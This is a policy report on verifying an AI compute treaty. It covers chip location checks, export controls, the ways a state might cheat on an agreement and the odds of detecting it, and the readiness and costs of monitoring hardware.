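The CSET report compares five ways to check where chips are: visiting sites, having owners mail in chips, video calls, inventory software, and geolocation. A good method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET found that only visits and delay-based geolocation meet all four conditions, and that inventory software is not secure enough. According to Eastland, the Chip Security Act would accept inventory monitoring instead of location tracking, so companies may be able to comply by using a method that CSET considers inadequate.

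The researchers compared the two that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Visits did not find more smuggled chips per dollar than delay checks in any of them. The researchers recommend visits mainly for following up suspicious results. According to Feldgoise, location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He also says delay checks have serious limitations.

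A smuggler can stop a chip from reporting its location by disconnecting it. If a million exported chips have to report and 1% are in storage or under repair at any time, 10,000 will not be reporting for innocent reasons. A stolen shipment of 5,000 would be only a third of the chips not reporting. Investigators could still narrow the search, since 5,000 chips from one buyer that stopped reporting in the same week would stand out. But the stolen chips would keep working, unlike chips that stop when their licence expires.

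Checking a chip's location also does little to identify who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad makes up two-fifths of China's total. The chips they rent could all pass a location check. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes remote access as the easiest way around the controls.

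The US government has begun to restrict these rentals separately. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on rented chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). ChinaTalk reports that the rule caps how much computing Chinese companies can rent and requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. But ownership can be as hard to trace as location. CBS News found two American firms with Chinese owners that had bought such chips, and reports that some such firms have leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia (*2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*).

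Informants may reveal smuggling that location signals cannot detect. In May 2026, the Senate passed a separate bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their reports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### China's objections

China regards tracking features as a security threat. In 2025, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia over suspected backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in) in its chips. They have also warned the company against adding tracking features or "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's response to such concerns: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

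The suspicion is plausible. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) reports, citing Reuters, that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments. The devices were in the shipments, not the chips, but a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder what else might be there. Some American proposals also go well beyond tracking. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* discusses the idea of chips that the United States could disable remotely.

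Supporters of the Chip Security Act can answer that it requires no such thing, and that in a delay check a chip only has to prove its identity. But China has no say in American law, and Congress could drop the clause on kill switches in a later bill. The June text would already have Commerce consider stronger mechanisms within two years and then annually for three more. A Chinese engineer would also have to confirm that the firmware that answers the landmark does nothing else, and both states would have the same difficulty with any complex foreign device.

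China can also avoid the issue by using its own chips. Its government discourages companies from buying American ones, although officials often ignore smuggling and made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Tang and Tran find that the American decision to sell H200s to China has not weakened China's effort to replace them. Mandatory tracking gives China another reason to continue. As Chinese chips replace Nvidia's, an American export rule covers fewer of the chips a treaty would need to count.

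### What carries over to a treaty

A fast reply limits how far away a chip can be, whether a customs officer or a treaty inspector is checking, as long as the chip's key is secret. The administrative experience from export controls would also be useful for a treaty. If the Act passes, the Commerce Department will learn three things for which nobody has good figures: how often compliant owners' chips stop responding, how long the owners take to explain why, and how much it costs to keep a register of chips in dozens of countries.

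A treaty needs much finer measurements than export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in. Treaty inspectors need to know whether a chip is at its declared site, and an error of 44 kilometres would let a state hide it in another building across the city. To place a chip within one kilometre, the verifier would need a reply within 10 microseconds, and a delay of a single millisecond inside the chip would add 100 kilometres to the circle. The landmark would also have to be very close. Seoul is about 950 kilometres from Beijing, so a landmark there could at best place a chip in Beijing somewhere within a large part of north-eastern China. American inspectors would need their own landmarks in China, with guards or seals to make sure that nobody moved them.

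A treaty would also face a stronger opponent. Smugglers can relabel crates and set up shell companies, but few could extract thousands of keys. A state could assign its best laboratories to the task, and Baker and colleagues expect that current chips would not withstand such an attack. CSET's judgement that delay checks are secure enough therefore applies to smuggling and should not be extended to a treaty between rivals.

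In another respect, a treaty would be easier to enforce than export controls. The owner of a smuggled chip gains nothing by letting it respond to a location check. Under a treaty, China could lawfully own the same chip, and would want it to respond so that inspectors did not count it as missing. Inspectors could also visit the site, whereas American officials have little chance of inspecting a data centre in China that runs on smuggled chips.

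Export controls cannot test whether two rivals would accept the same check on each other. The United States chooses the device, runs the register and exempts chips at home, where most of the world's AI computing power is. The controls are meant to keep the chips out of China. A US–Chinese agreement would have to let Chinese landmark servers time replies from US data centres, and the Chip Security Act does not provide for that.

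## How a state might cheat and how likely it is to be caught

A state that wanted to break an AI treaty would have more options than a chip smuggler, who mostly has to fool customs officers and resellers. It could keep chips off the register, hide a data centre, misreport the work done at a declared one, tamper with the verifier's equipment, or prepare secretly and then openly withdraw from the agreement. Each design described so far works against only some of these methods.

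| What the state does | Checks that could reveal it | Checks that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps chips off the register | Comparison of factory, memory and sales records; informants | Network taps, weight snapshots, replay and location checks, which cover only known chips |
| Hides a site | Satellite images, electricity records, informants, challenge inspections | Every device installed at declared sites |
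| Misdescribes a workload on declared chips | Weight snapshots, taps with replay, FlexHEG's count of operations | Chip counts, satellite images, location checks |
| Tampers with a verifying device | Seals, guards, random inspections, duplicate devices that the other side trusts | Any check that relies on that device or its key |
| Leaves openly after preparing | Almost any check, once the state has left | All of them, while the preparations are legal |

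### Where each kind of cheating leaves traces

Chips have already gone missing on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence, mostly in indictments and press investigations, of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China or missing by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, or about 3.3% of AI computing power sold worldwide by then. If a treaty began now, China could declare these chips or hide them. American sales records would not show which it had done, only that buyers in Malaysia or elsewhere could not account for what they had bought. Inspectors looking for missing chips would also have to give as little notice as possible. Allen told a US House committee in written testimony that smugglers have deceived inspectors who announced their visits.

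A large hidden site could generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough for 100,000 H100s. Small sites would be hard to find because there are so many candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If one of 1,000 plausible buildings in a country held a secret cluster, inspectors choosing at random would have a 2% chance of finding it that year.

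Inspectors need tips from whistleblowers. Scher suggests offering them anonymous channels, asylum for themselves and their families, and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to detect at declared sites is the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. The chips, the model and the amount of traffic would all match the declaration, so auditors would have to read a sample of the prompts and answers.

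If a state disables a verifying device such as a network tap, the device's hashes stop arriving and the verifier knows at once. To tamper with it undetected, the state would have to make it send plausible false hashes and keep matching data ready for audits that might come years later and use better software.

A state could leave the treaty openly instead of cheating in secret, and much of the preparation could be legal. It could fill its declared sites with new chips, collect training data and hire researchers, then expel the inspectors. *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario for a joint US–Chinese slowdown by the American non-profit AI Futures Project, faced this objection. According to a list of open questions about the plan, Tom Davidson criticised it for adding "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that a state could quickly redirect if the agreement collapsed. Limiting the total number of chips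 would reduce this danger. Hardware that blocks forbidden runs would also reduce it, as long as the state had not already learned to unlock it.

In the scenario described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each side's chips would be within the other's reach. If the deal broke down, each side could move to seize the other's chips, and the owner would destroy them first. This could deter either side from leaving the deal suddenly better than any sensor, but both governments would have to leave their most valuable machines almost undefended.

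### How many records to check

Random checks are most useful against false declarations at known sites. The chance of finding at least one false record follows the formula used earlier for the chip register, where p is now the false share of the records and n is the number of checks:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 ÷ p.

A state with 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If every record covers the same amount of computing, a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes up about 0.08% of the records.

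| Secret run | Share of the year's records | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% | Checks for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.08% | 3,800 | 5,800 | 8,700 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.8% | 380 | 580 | 870 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many checks. Finding small runs in a large stock of chips adds more. With a million H100s, the same 10²⁴ run's share is a tenth as large, so the verifier needs ten times as many checks. Shavit's snapshot scheme follows the same logic but samples chips instead of records.

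The formula assumes that a check always detects a false record. If a check detects one only with probability d, the verifier must replace p with p × d. A replay test that detects half of the false records doubles the number of checks needed for the 10²⁴ run to about 7,600. If a forgery always passes the test, d is zero and extra checks do not help.

A state could also make every record slightly wrong instead of making a few completely false. It might overstate the computing that each permitted job needed and use the difference for secret work. Every check would then find only a small discrepancy, within the verifier's tolerance. The power measurements by Kimpson and colleagues left such a margin even in the best case. More checks of the same kind would not catch this cheating, so the verifier would need more accurate ones.

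### When an alarm means nothing

Some checks fail even when the record is accurate. At one false alarm per 1,000 checks, 3,800 checks a year produce about four false alarms. If the state is hiding a 10²⁴ FLOP run, the same checks also find about three false records. The verifier then sees about seven alarms instead of four, and cannot tell from the number alone which ones come from false records.

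The 95% figure is therefore misleading unless someone can explain each alarm. An honest state would have at least one alarm in 98% of years, so a single alarm is almost no evidence of cheating. If the verifier acted only on eight or more alarms in a year, it would act against an honest state in about 4% of years, but against the cheating state in only about 37%. The verifier would need roughly 25,000 checks to restore a detection rate of around 95% by counting alarms without investigating them.

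According to Cankaya, this ambiguity can damage a treaty in two ways. A cheating state has less to fear from the checks if it can pass off a suspicious result as a malfunction, and the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. He cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on unclear technical evidence. He wants the system tested in advance, and he wants the states to agree on an investigation that ends by attributing the mismatch to either a fault or a deliberate act, but he leaves the details to them.

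One possible procedure would begin with the cheapest explanations:

1. The auditors repeat the check on each cluster in the sealed room. A random memory error should disappear.
2. They run the same software on a test machine with the same model of chip. A software bug should reappear there, even though the machine has never done any secret work.
3. They check more records from the same chips and the same week.
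4. If the mismatch is still unexplained, inspectors examine the chips, the tap and the power readings on site.

When a record fails a check, checking 100 more from the same group of chips that week could, in many cases, quickly show whether the failure was an accident. If it was, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the 100 would fail, whereas about 50 would fail if half of the group's records that week were false. A state that cheats carefully would spread its false records thinly over many groups of chips, but its secret job would then have to run in small pieces that could exchange data only through links the verifier had tapped.

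The procedure also needs a deadline and a rule for missing evidence. Under Cankaya's rule, missing data count as a failed check. Without such a rule, any state could avoid answering an awkward question by deleting the records. The rule may seem harsh on a state whose disk has broken, but honest states can protect themselves by keeping several copies.

### When cheating fails to pay

The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell coined the term "covert adversary" for an opponent that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Cankaya applies their idea to treaties. In ordinary computer security, the defender has to stop every attack, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. A covert adversary, however, has to avoid every mistake, because a single one exposes it. This makes it cheaper to defend against, as MIRI also argues in its survey of side channels.

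The condition for deterrence follows from comparing two outcomes. Let G be what the state gains if its cheating stays secret, P the penalty if the verifier detects it, and q the chance of detection. Honest compliance counts as zero. Cheating fails to pay when:

(1 − q) × G − q × P < 0

which is the same as:

q > G ÷ (G + P)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, the chance of detection has to be above 50% to deter a state. If the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10% chance is enough. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, the chance has to be 95%.

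This assumes that a state loses its gain when the verifier detects the cheating. But Shavit's inspectors might find a secret run a month after it ended, when the state had already copied the finished model. If the state keeps the gain either way, the condition becomes q > G ÷ P. When the gain is larger than the penalty, even certain detection would not deter the state. A slower check can therefore be much worse than a faster one, even if both detect the same share of violations.

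If a government believes that superintelligence would give it lasting dominance over its rivals, G may be larger than any penalty short of war. If G is a thousand times the penalty, the inequality requires the chance of detection to be above 99.9%. This may be practical for declared records, since 8,700 checks would be enough in the earlier example if each one were reliable. But nobody knows how to be 99.9% sure that a large country has no hidden data centre.

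Fear can be as strong a motive as ambition. Suppose a government thinks that its rival is cheating and expects to lose L if it keeps to the rules itself. Cheating then fails to pay only if:

q > (G + L) ÷ (G + P)

Once L is as large as P, even the certainty of being caught does not deter a state from cheating. Good evidence that the rival is complying lowers L, so inspecting the rival also reduces a state's own temptation to cheat.

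So far we have treated the chance of detection as fixed, but it depends on how often the verifier chooses to check. Game theorists call this an inspection game. If the state always complies, the verifier is tempted to save money by checking less, which makes cheating worthwhile again. In the simplest version, an inspection costs c, always finds a violation, and is worth B to the verifier when it does. The two sides reach a balance in which the state cheats with probability c ÷ B. If an inspection costs a hundredth of what catching a violation is worth, the state cheats 1% of the time. A higher penalty lets the verifier inspect less often but does not reduce cheating in this balance. A treaty can avoid the problem by fixing the number of checks in advance, just high enough that the state would expect to lose by cheating.

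### Estimates for secret AI projects

A supplement to *Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before a deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval and assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The figures come from a reader's quotation of the supplement in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's open questions.

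By this estimate, a state could hide 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, the smaller stock could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks, and the larger one could reach 10²⁷ in a little over three months. A state with either stock could therefore break any of the published training bans within a year, except that the smaller stock would take about four years to reach 10²⁷.

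The range may be too low for a treaty signed soon, because Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is more than twice 280,000. However, the scenario's deal takes place in 2029, when the chips smuggled by 2025 will be a smaller part of a much larger world stock. China would also probably declare some of the smuggled chips.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, puts the share of chips that investigators could trace at 98.5%. Hamamoto points out that in the scenario's main text, no more than about 1% is hidden. In the story, investigators cannot locate about 1% of the computing power from sales records, satellite images help them find half of that, and governments offer money and amnesty for the rest. These steps are plausible, but nobody has tried them.

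In their summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report a similar claim that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. The estimates in the section on moving chips are less reassuring, with only 62% to 90% of the world's computing power in clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, but they depend on a guess about how common small clusters are.

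Alexander reports that a secret project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting computing power to a tenth would make AI's rapid self-improvement about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a process that took one year with all the world's chips would take about 26 years with 1.5% of them, or 10 to 44 years across the interval. But the researchers say that they remain very uncertain and that members of their team had different intuitions about secret projects. The delay would be shorter if the secret project obtained better algorithms from the permitted work.

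A slow project gives investigators more time to find it. With a 20% chance of discovery each year, a secret project would have only an 11% chance of staying undetected for ten years. This calculation assumes that each year's chance is independent of the others, but if analysts missed a building in the first year because it looked like a warehouse, they will probably miss it in the second year for the same reason.

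### Why the odds do not simply multiply

The same mistake is easy to make when combining different checks. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect states to be able to get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until much more research is done. Suppose that each layer still had a 50% chance of exposing a violation. If all six were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

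1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%

A state could defeat three layers at once by putting the secret project in an undeclared building, because the chip features, taps and sensors are all somewhere else. The remaining three layers give about an 88% chance of detection. If the state also picks a small, loyal staff and keeps them away from interviewers, whistleblower programmes and interviews may fail together, leaving only national intelligence, with a 50% chance of detection.

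Different checks of the same site can also fail for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining independent search methods, but searches using satellites, aircraft and electricity records all depend on detecting cooling equipment or power use, and all become less useful as the site gets smaller. At a declared site, someone who stole a chip's signing key could forge its weight snapshots, its count of operations and its replies to location checks.

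A simple correction is to include the chance c that one trick defeats every check. If k checks would otherwise be independent, each with a chance q of success, then:

chance of detection = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ]

If six checks each have a 50% chance of catching a violation and they fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 98%. If there is also a 30% chance that a single cause defeats all six, the chance of detection falls to 69%, and adding more checks of the same kind cannot raise it above 70%. To do better, the verifier has to reduce that 30% by using evidence that fails for different reasons.

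A verifier cannot average the odds of detection across different ways of cheating, because a state will choose the one least likely to be caught. If audits would expose 99% of secret runs at declared sites but searches would find only 30% of hidden sites, extra audits would not improve the 30%. Informants would, because the technicians at a hidden site know what it is even if it looks like a warehouse from above. If a site had 200 staff and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87%. This calculation assumes that each person acts independently, but a government could silence many of them at once by threatening their families.

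## How ready the designs are, what they cost and how long they would take

Whistleblower programmes can reveal sites that satellites and network taps miss, and states could set them up sooner than almost any other check. Baker and colleagues call them ready to implement because they need no new technology. The hardware designs are less ready, and most have never run as a complete system.

| Design | What exists | Works on existing chips? | Access it needs | Published estimate of the time needed |
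|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Long practice in arms control, but no register of AI chips | Yes | Sites, factories and sales records | Under a year for the register (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Satellite searches | Commercial images and public surveys | Yes | None | In use now |
| Location checks by signal delay | Nvidia's tracking service | Many of them | Landmark servers and a secret key in each chip | 2–4 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
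| Network taps, replay and a sealed audit room | Commercial taps, small replay experiments, a simulated gateway | Yes | Guards and devices at the site, secret data inside the room | Weeks or months, as a goal (Cankaya) |
| Caps on link speed | Prototype for single server trays | Yes | Network equipment, but not code | Only minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Weight snapshots on the chip | Paper design, forgery tests on small models | Some, after a firmware update | Sampled chips and full training records | 1–3 years for chips that can sign securely (Scher and Thiergart) |
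| FlexHEG | Early prototypes | Only as an add-on | Sealed enclosures and occasional inspections | 2–5 years (Scher and Thiergart); 3.7–7.9 years through new chips (Petrie and Aarne) |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Laboratory proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters | Yes | Committed data, which stay hidden | Unknown |

The times in the last column do not all measure the same thing. Cankaya's weeks or months are a goal for deploying equipment that factories can already make, and do not include engineering and testing. Scher and Thiergart's estimates, published in November 2024, cover both design and deployment. They expected location checks to take two to four years, and Nvidia released its tracking service after 18 months. But they also wanted each chip's secret key to survive a physical attack, and nobody has shown that Nvidia's would.

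### Where the published assessments part

Harack and colleagues rate how verifiable several kinds of agreement are now and how verifiable they would be after five years of serious effort. They rate rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable now but verifiable after that effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the rating only improves from "very limited" to "limited". They consider agreements to pool resources for a shared goal already verifiable, because members of such projects can normally see what happens to the resources.

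*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* seems more pessimistic. It grades 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative, and uses the more cautious grade where its sources disagree. Eight of the mechanisms, including cloud companies' billing records, power meters and export controls, have a version that governments could use today. Only one of the eight, physical inspection, is in the group meant for confirming another party's claims. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most, such as on-chip operation counters and proofs of training, are in the category without working prototypes.

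The two assessments largely agree about the present. Harack and colleagues also think that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but they are optimistic about what five years of work could achieve. They also consider different equipment. One of their schemes needs special-purpose devices in data centres and a jointly checked data centre that can process secrets. The list of 20 mechanisms does not include network taps, so its low grades for on-chip devices are weak evidence against that scheme.

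The assessments also differ because they assume different levels of trust. The taxonomy rates training-run detection software as deployable because it reached 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud data centres. That may be good enough for a regulator whose cloud companies report honestly. But a rival state would disguise its work, and one disguise cut accuracy to about 43% in experiments by Rahman and Tajdari, so the software should be rated lower for treaty use.

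Scher and Thiergart assume the most help from governments, with political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also assume that access, such as visits by inspectors, can substitute for technology. Their "medium" rating means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the technical problems in a year. They have low confidence in most of their ratings.

Harack and colleagues make more pessimistic assumptions about the task itself. They assume that states can train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve rapidly, and that even secret military uses of AI may need detailed rules. Their "yes" after five years therefore applies to a difficult case, though it depends on someone making the effort.

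*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a figure of 18 months to four years to develop chips with built-in monitoring and four more years for them to spread. If work began in January 2027, that process would end between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. From the same start date, Petrie and Aarne's figures give late 2030 to late 2034, and Scher and Thiergart's two to five years give the start of 2029 to the end of 2031. Scher and Thiergart's dates are earlier partly because they allow inspectors to add FlexHEG devices to existing chips.

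Five years looks plausible for taps and audits at declared sites, because most of the parts are already on sale, but less plausible for monitoring built into chips. Hostile testing has barely begun for either, and a serious flaw could force engineers to start over.

### The bill for one large data centre

Cankaya wants a complete retrofit to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. His limit for the taps alone is 5%. These are targets for what companies and governments might accept. No one has installed the whole system, so the figures below are estimates based on component prices and small experiments.

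Take a site with 200,000 AI chips. Cankaya calculates that its traffic with the outside world would come to about 600 gigabits per second, and allows for a hundred times as much. The taps would then need about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450:

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

He compares this with xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. The taps at the edge would add about 0.01% to that cost, taps on the storage network 0.3% to 0.5%, and taps on the optical links between AI chips another 0.2% to 1.5%. MIRI estimates that the parts for enclosures, jammers, sensors and other physical defences would cost less than 1%.

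The next table adds the costs other than parts, assuming a working life of four years. The basic version has taps only at the edge, and the thorough version also has them on the internal networks.

| Item | Basis | Basic version | Thorough version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge | Component prices | $1 million | $1 million |
| Taps on internal networks | Up to 2% of the site's price | none | $186 million |
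| Physical defences | Up to 1% of the site's price | $93 million | $93 million |
| Audit room | Three racks at $4 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Drives for the owner's records | 90,000 a year at an assumed $600 | $216 million | $216 million |
| Guards and inspectors | 100 people at an assumed $200,000 a year | $80 million | $80 million |
| Computing time lost to monthly memory wipes | 43 minutes each, or 24 hours with disks | $9 million | $306 million |
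| Total | | $411 million (4.4%) | $894 million (9.6%) |

The 100 guards and inspectors would staff 20 posts around the clock, at about five people per post. The wipe times are Amodo Design's projections for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, applied here to a whole site that is wiped all at once. A site idle 3.3% of the time wastes 3.3% of its cost, or $306 million.

Both versions stay below Cankaya's 10% limit, though the thorough one only just does. In the basic version, equipment other than the drives costs 1.1% of the site's price, which is close to his ideal. Storage, staff and lost time account for the other three-quarters of the version's cost. If compression shrank the records to a tenth of their size, the basic version would cost about $217 million, or 2.3% of the site's price.

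The estimate leaves out design, testing, electricity and the verifier's staff and laboratories. It also assumes that the taps are reliable. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips might earn $100,000 a day from selling its output, so if a faulty tap interrupted the unit's work, the lost income could soon exceed the price of the tap.

Chip-based designs have different costs. Petrie and Aarne put the computing power needed to encrypt an H100's links at 3% of the chip's total, which would be worth about $280 million at this site. The security parts might add another 5% to the price of each chip. Location checks are far cheaper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmark servers. A treaty would need a denser, guarded network, which would cost more.

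Verification would cost proportionally more at small sites. At Colossus prices, 1,000 chips cost about $46.5 million. Staffing two guard posts at a site that size would take ten people and cost $2 million a year, which over four years comes to 17% of the hardware's price. That is well above Cankaya's limit even without the cost of taps, and it is a strong financial reason to move chips into larger sites.

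### An order of work

States could begin with registers, inspections and whistleblower programmes. Companies could also begin keeping the records needed for exact replay. If they don't, auditors may be unable to check today's work, however good their tools become.

A cooperative data centre could soon measure the traffic that enters and leaves it, which is the main unknown for taps at its edge. This would not require changing any chips or signing a treaty.

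Answering other questions requires a test site. Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting with one AI server, one gateway and one machine that checks the records. They expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time. The next test could use a unit of 256 H100 chips, worth about $10 million, to include the fast links between servers that a single-server setup lacks.

Engineers at such a site would have to settle several practical matters that Cankaya leaves open:

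- how to install the taps so that neither side can tamper with them during construction;
- how to power the taps and the audit room without turning the power cables into a path for leaks;
- how to raise an alarm when two devices disagree, if one side may be trying to block it.

A separate team should then try to smuggle work past the monitors. Commercial security products are a useful starting point, but their safeguards may reassure the owner without reassuring a rival state. For example, the German company Infodas makes a network card approved for German, EU and NATO secrets, and configures the card's main chip in a secure facility after manufacture to guard against hidden circuits.

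Manufacturing could cause delays even after a prototype succeeds. The best power-line filters against eavesdropping are made in small numbers, and workers assemble and test them largely by hand. Random sampling of internal traffic may need optical switches, which are also in limited supply. A timeline of weeks or months would be realistic only after suppliers had prepared for mass production.

Guarantee processors and better-protected keys require new chips, so their designers need to start first if states want them in the 2030s. Scher and Thiergart list FlexHEG among the work that must begin early, along with trusted computing facilities, chips that can only run finished models, and protection against the theft of model weights.

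*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives another reason to develop new chip features quickly. Governments can impose them fairly easily while a few firms make nearly all the advanced chips, but developing them may take as long as that concentration lasts. This is less of a problem for taps on optical links, because inspectors can fit them regardless of who made the chips.

### Who is building and who is paying

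Small companies and non-profit institutes do much of the practical work. Amodo Design, which built the memory-wiping test and the link-speed prototype, is continuing its work on network taps and hiring more engineers. TamperSec is developing enclosures that protect AI hardware from physical tampering.

Lucid Computing has designed a retrofit that restricts traffic in data centres so that training a model significantly larger than today's biggest becomes extremely inefficient. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* presents this as a substantial deterrent, based on the company's own analysis of current training methods. The loss of efficiency depends on which model a cheat chooses to train. Because the design targets such large models, it would do less for a treaty that banned smaller training runs or had to lower its threshold every year.

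Governments have mainly funded work on related problems. The US Department of Defense's prototype protects computing from outsiders. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) likewise describes sites that would use separate compartments and one-way data links to protect AI models from the most capable foreign states. RAND says operators could build them now with proven technology. Treaty designers could reuse many of the parts, but would still need checks on the operator.

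ARIA and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have backed verification work on FlexHEG. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA pay for the remaining research. They also suggest that AI companies volunteer for pilot projects, and that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a public contest run by the US standards agency NIST test the results by attacking them.

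The sums are small compared with the cost of the data centres. Petrie and Aarne's upper estimate for a working FlexHEG is $100 million, about 1% of the price of Colossus 1. Cankaya thinks a shortage of people and the lack of a shared plan are holding the field back. He is looking in particular for engineers who know networks, hardware and security, but AI companies want to hire them too.
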